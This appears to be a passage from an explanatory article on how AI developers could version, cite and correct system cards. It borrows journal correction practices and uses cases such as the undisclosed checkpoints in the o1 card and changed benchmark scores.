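The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has the most directly useful rules. In *Corrections and Version Control*, it asks journals to publish a notice that details the changes and cites the original article, post a new version with the dates of the changes, and archive every earlier version. Journals may keep the earlier versions private and supply them on request, but this is less helpful than leaving them online.

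The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journals on errors and misconduct. According to the publishing software company Scholastica, COPE advises that a notice identify the article, the type of update, the reason for it and who is issuing it, and that the notice and the article link to each other. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE's 2025 retraction guidelines allow a journal to name the person who raised the problem, with that person's permission. A developer could do the same for someone who reports an error in a system card.

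Under COPE's *Retraction Guidelines* (2019, replaced in 2025), a journal usually shouldn't retract an article if its main findings are still reliable and a correction could deal with the errors. By that standard, the o1 system card needed only a correction. A card would need something closer to a retraction if its main safety conclusion depended on tests of the wrong model.

*Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), from the American standards body NISO, gives detailed advice on telling people about a retraction. It doesn't cover ordinary corrections, though NISO suggests that some of the advice may be relevant to them. NISO asks publishers to make the notice free to read, link to it from the top of the article's page and send the information to databases that hold copies. It also asks them to consider telling researchers whose work is closely related,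 such as those who reused the article's data.

NISO also recommends stamping "RETRACTED" and the date on the PDF. A similar stamp on a replaced system card would help people who follow an old link, but the stamped file would no longer match the hash in earlier citations. The developer could avoid this by offering both the stamped file and the untouched original.

Some changes should stay private. PKP, which develops software for journals, recommends making changes to authors' names as invisible as possible, partly to protect transgender authors. A developer might also have to remove instructions that could help someone build a weapon, or a tester's personal details. It could then describe the kind of information it removed without repeating it.

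### What version numbers and DOIs can do

Earlier versions of a paper on arXiv stay available even if the authors withdraw it, according to *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017). The arXiv page for the 2024 study by Aquarius and colleagues gives one identifier for the paper and another, ending in "v1", for the version. It also lists the file size and the submission time to the second.

A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent identifier that leads to a publication's current web address, which the publisher has to update if the page moves. This prevents dead links but not content drift, because a journal can replace a figure without changing the DOI. The DOI that arXiv issues for a paper doesn't specify a version, so a careful citation also needs the version number. Some repositories, such as Zenodo, issue a DOI for each version and another for all versions together. An AI developer could get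 both kinds by depositing its system cards there.

Readers can compare the two arXiv versions of DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1. The first, posted on January 22, 2025, is 22 pages long, and the second, posted on January 4, 2026, is 86 pages long. Nature published a peer-reviewed version in September 2025, along with the reviewers' comments and DeepSeek's replies. The reviewers' comments help to explain some of the additions in the second arXiv version.

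Authors don't have to list their changes when they post a new version to arXiv, so readers may have to compare the files to find them. The paper's main arXiv address now opens the 86-page version. Readers who follow a 2025 citation to that address will find dozens of pages that the person citing it couldn't have seen.

### Why corrections don't reach copied figures

A figure can lose an important label when someone copies it. OpenAI copied o1's 13% score on professional-level hacking challenges into the o3-mini card without naming the checkpoint tested, although it had added that information to the o1 card six weeks earlier.

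It is unclear whether the score then spread to academic papers, leaderboards or datasets, and whether any of them name the checkpoint. The checkpoint could easily get left out, because someone making a table of scores usually records the model's name, the number and a link, and the checkpoint is in a different section of the card. Other people could then copy the table without opening the card. OpenAI has no list of these copies and can't notify the people who made them.

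Missing labels are especially hard to catch later. If a developer changes a score, someone who checks the original card will see that the numbers no longer match. But o1's score was 13% both before and after OpenAI named the checkpoint, so a person who checked only the number would think the table was right.

Journals have partly solved this problem by registering retractions in shared databases. Some reference software uses them to warn researchers who cite a retracted paper. Julia Rohrer, a psychologist at Leipzig University, told Retraction Watch that researchers should get similar alerts for lengthy corrections. Developers could make such alerts possible for system cards by publishing corrections as a feed that software can read. Leaderboards could then mark affected scores automatically.

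### How to cite a report that may change

1. Name the version. Give the title, the format (PDF or web page) and the date of the latest changelog entry or revision note. If there isn't one, give the date on the cover and write "no revisions listed".
2. Link to an archived copy as well as the live page.
3. Record the hash of the saved file.
4. Give the page number, or the section heading if the report is a web page. For a score, also name the checkpoint and any unusual settings.
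5. Give the date of reading. In the first few days after a release, add the time and time zone.

The archived copy is the most important part of the citation, because it lets readers see the text even if the developer later deletes it. The date of reading is much less useful alone, since it doesn't show readers what the report said that day. A hash doesn't help anyone find the report, so the writer of a short article can keep it in the research notes if there is no room for it.

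Bowers, Stanton and Zittrain suggest that journalists decide before linking whether readers should see the current page or the page as it was at the time of writing. Readers need the old version when the link supports a claim about what a developer reported, and both versions when it supports advice on whether a model is safe to use now.

Here is a sample citation for the web version of the o1 card. The writer fills in the details in parentheses from the saved copy.

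> OpenAI, *OpenAI o1 System Card*, web version, dated December 5, 2024, with a section added December 19, 2024. "Scope of testing", last paragraph. Live page: (address). Archived copy: (address and time saved). SHA-256 hash of saved file: (hash). Read on (date).

The citation specifies the web version because the launch PDF has different text. The two dates aren't enough to identify the text, since OpenAI made at least one undated edit. OpenAI also posted the card to arXiv in December 2024. That copy is easier to cite because it has a version number, but the writer should first check that it contains the passage in question.

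The sentence that uses the source should be just as precise. For example, it should say "a near-final version of o1 solved 13% of the professional-level challenges", since writing only "o1" would be misleading.

If a cited report changes, the writer should reread the passage and decide whether it still supports the claim. If it doesn't, the article needs its own correction. If the developer only changed the wording, the original citation can stay because it leads to the version the writer used.

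### How to correct a published report

1. Give the new version a number and date, and put both on the cover and in the file name.
2. Quote the old and new text, or give the old and new figures.
3. Explain the reason. For a score, specify whether the developer ran the test again, regraded the answers or had published the wrong number.
4. List the conclusions that the error affects, and correct every summary, caption and chart that repeats it.
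5. Keep the old file online at its own address. Link each version to the other.
6. Tell people who relied on the old version, including outside evaluators, the operators of leaderboards and anyone who reported the error.

The fourth step takes the most thought, but it could have caught the outdated caption that Anthropic left under its corrected impossible-tasks results.

When the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) revises its recommendations, it publishes a clean copy and an annotated copy that shows the changes. Developers could easily do the same with a long system card, since most word processors can mark the differences between two drafts.

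The table contains a sample notice for the missing checkpoints in the o1 card. OpenAI didn't publish this notice. It combines what the company disclosed on December 19 with the details readers would have needed.

| Item | Model text |
|---|---|
| Version | OpenAI o1 System Card, version 1.1, December 19, 2024. Version 1.0, from December 5, is still available at (address). |
| Error | Version 1.0 did not list the checkpoints or match them to the test results. |
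| Old text | The results "pertain to the full family of o1 models". |
| New text | We ran the safety and multilingual evaluations on o1-dec5-release. We used o1-near-final-checkpoint for the Preparedness evaluations and external red teaming. |
| Reason | (OpenAI explains why it left out the list.) |
| Changed scores | None. |
| Affected conclusions | The hacking and autonomy scores are for a slightly older model than the one we released. Where o1 scored below o1-preview on these tests, the released model may have done better. We believe our risk ratings still apply, because both checkpoints have the same base model and the later improvements were small. |
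| Unaffected conclusions | The results on resisting jailbreaks are for the released model. |
| People notified | Our outside testers, and everyone who had asked which model we tested. |

Only OpenAI could fill in the row for the reason, and it would also have to settle other questions before publishing the notice. The model text leaves out the tests of o1's written reasoning because the card contains conflicting information about which model OpenAI used for them. OpenAI also says in the card that the American and British government AI safety institutes tested "a version of the o1 model", but doesn't identify the version.

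The row on unaffected conclusions is unusual, but it would have shown that Zvi Mowshowitz was wrong to guess that o1's poor jailbreak score came from an older model.

An outsider who finds an uncorrected error can send the developer the exact passage and the evidence, then publish both if the developer doesn't respond. Aquarius and colleagues have written a free guide to reporting stealth corrections in journals, and most of its readers can post their findings on PubPeer. System cards have no comparable public forum, so reports of errors are scattered across newsletters, social media and news articles. A shared list, with the old and new text of each change, would make these reports easier to find.

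### Objections to formal corrections

**Long changelogs can bury important changes.** This is a reasonable complaint about Anthropic's list, which puts a changed risk rating alongside a change to American spelling. Rohrer also warned that people's attention is limited. She wants publishers to keep every version and have clear rules about which changes need flagging. A journal once silently added a missing middle initial to one of her papers, and she thought that was fine.

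Journals have tried several ways to separate important changes from trivial ones. MDPI's *Amending the Scientific Record* describes a system in which minor corrections get a note in the article and major ones also get a separate notice. infoDOCKET's *Amending published articles* (2017) summarizes a proposal to give every change the same kind of notice, graded "insubstantial", "substantial" or "complete". The notice would also disclose whether any of the people issuing it disagreed. A developer could use a simpler version, listing material changes first and all others underneath.

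People disagree about which changes are minor. The R Journal, which covers statistical software, has a policy called *Post-publication changes* that classifies corrections to authors' affiliations and funding information as "cosmetic". Aquarius and colleagues count silent changes to the same kinds of information as stealth corrections. Developers also have a reason to label embarrassing changes as minor. Tom Heyman, a researcher at Leiden University, told Retraction Watch that silent changes to articles often seemed to have a large effect, whereas public notices regularly described changes as minor. A developer should quote the old and new text even for changes it considers minor, so readers can decide for themselves.

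**Formal notices slow down corrections.** The first case Aquarius found supports this objection. The journal replaced the figure months before the notice appeared, so readers would have had the wrong figure for longer if the replacement had waited for the notice.

However, a developer can warn people before it finishes the explanation. As soon as it finds a serious error, it could post a dated sentence such as "We are checking the hacking scores in Section 5" and add the details later. Journals use expressions of concern in a similar way. AI companies can move faster than journals, which may have to wait for a university to investigate. Anthropic dated about half of its changelog entries within two days of a model's release, so keeping a record doesn't have to take months.

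Openness invites criticism, which gives developers a reason to hide mistakes. *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) argues that science has made this problem worse by treating errors in published papers as disasters. Software companies routinely release programs with bugs and then fix them, but one published error can badly damage a scientist's career. The paper concludes that people hide errors when the consequences of admitting them are too severe, and recommends making corrections a routine part of publishing.

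Hiding a change can also draw more criticism than admitting it. This happened with OpenAI's Astra scores, but only because the Internet Archive had saved the earlier figures. If nobody has a copy of the old report, a silent change may go unnoticed. If only one company lists its errors, it can look less careful than its competitors, so developers would find it easier to be open if they all followed the same rule.

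Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Forlini that companies should report what has changed about a test whenever they revise a benchmark score. A company could add one line under its table of scores with the old score, the date, and whether the checkpoint, computing limit, harness or grading changed. If it had published the wrong number, it could say so there.

Under Chen's proposal, OpenAI would have had to add a line when Astra's hallucination rate halved and another when it went back up. Readers could then have seen whether the lower rate came from different test conditions or a mistake. The proposal wouldn't cover changes to risk statements, or an omission like the one in the o1 card, where no score changed. Those would still need a full correction notice.

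Leaderboards and academic conferences could require an archived copy and a version date for every score a company submits, without waiting for developers to agree on a norm. They could also mark a score as unconfirmed if the company later changes it without explanation.
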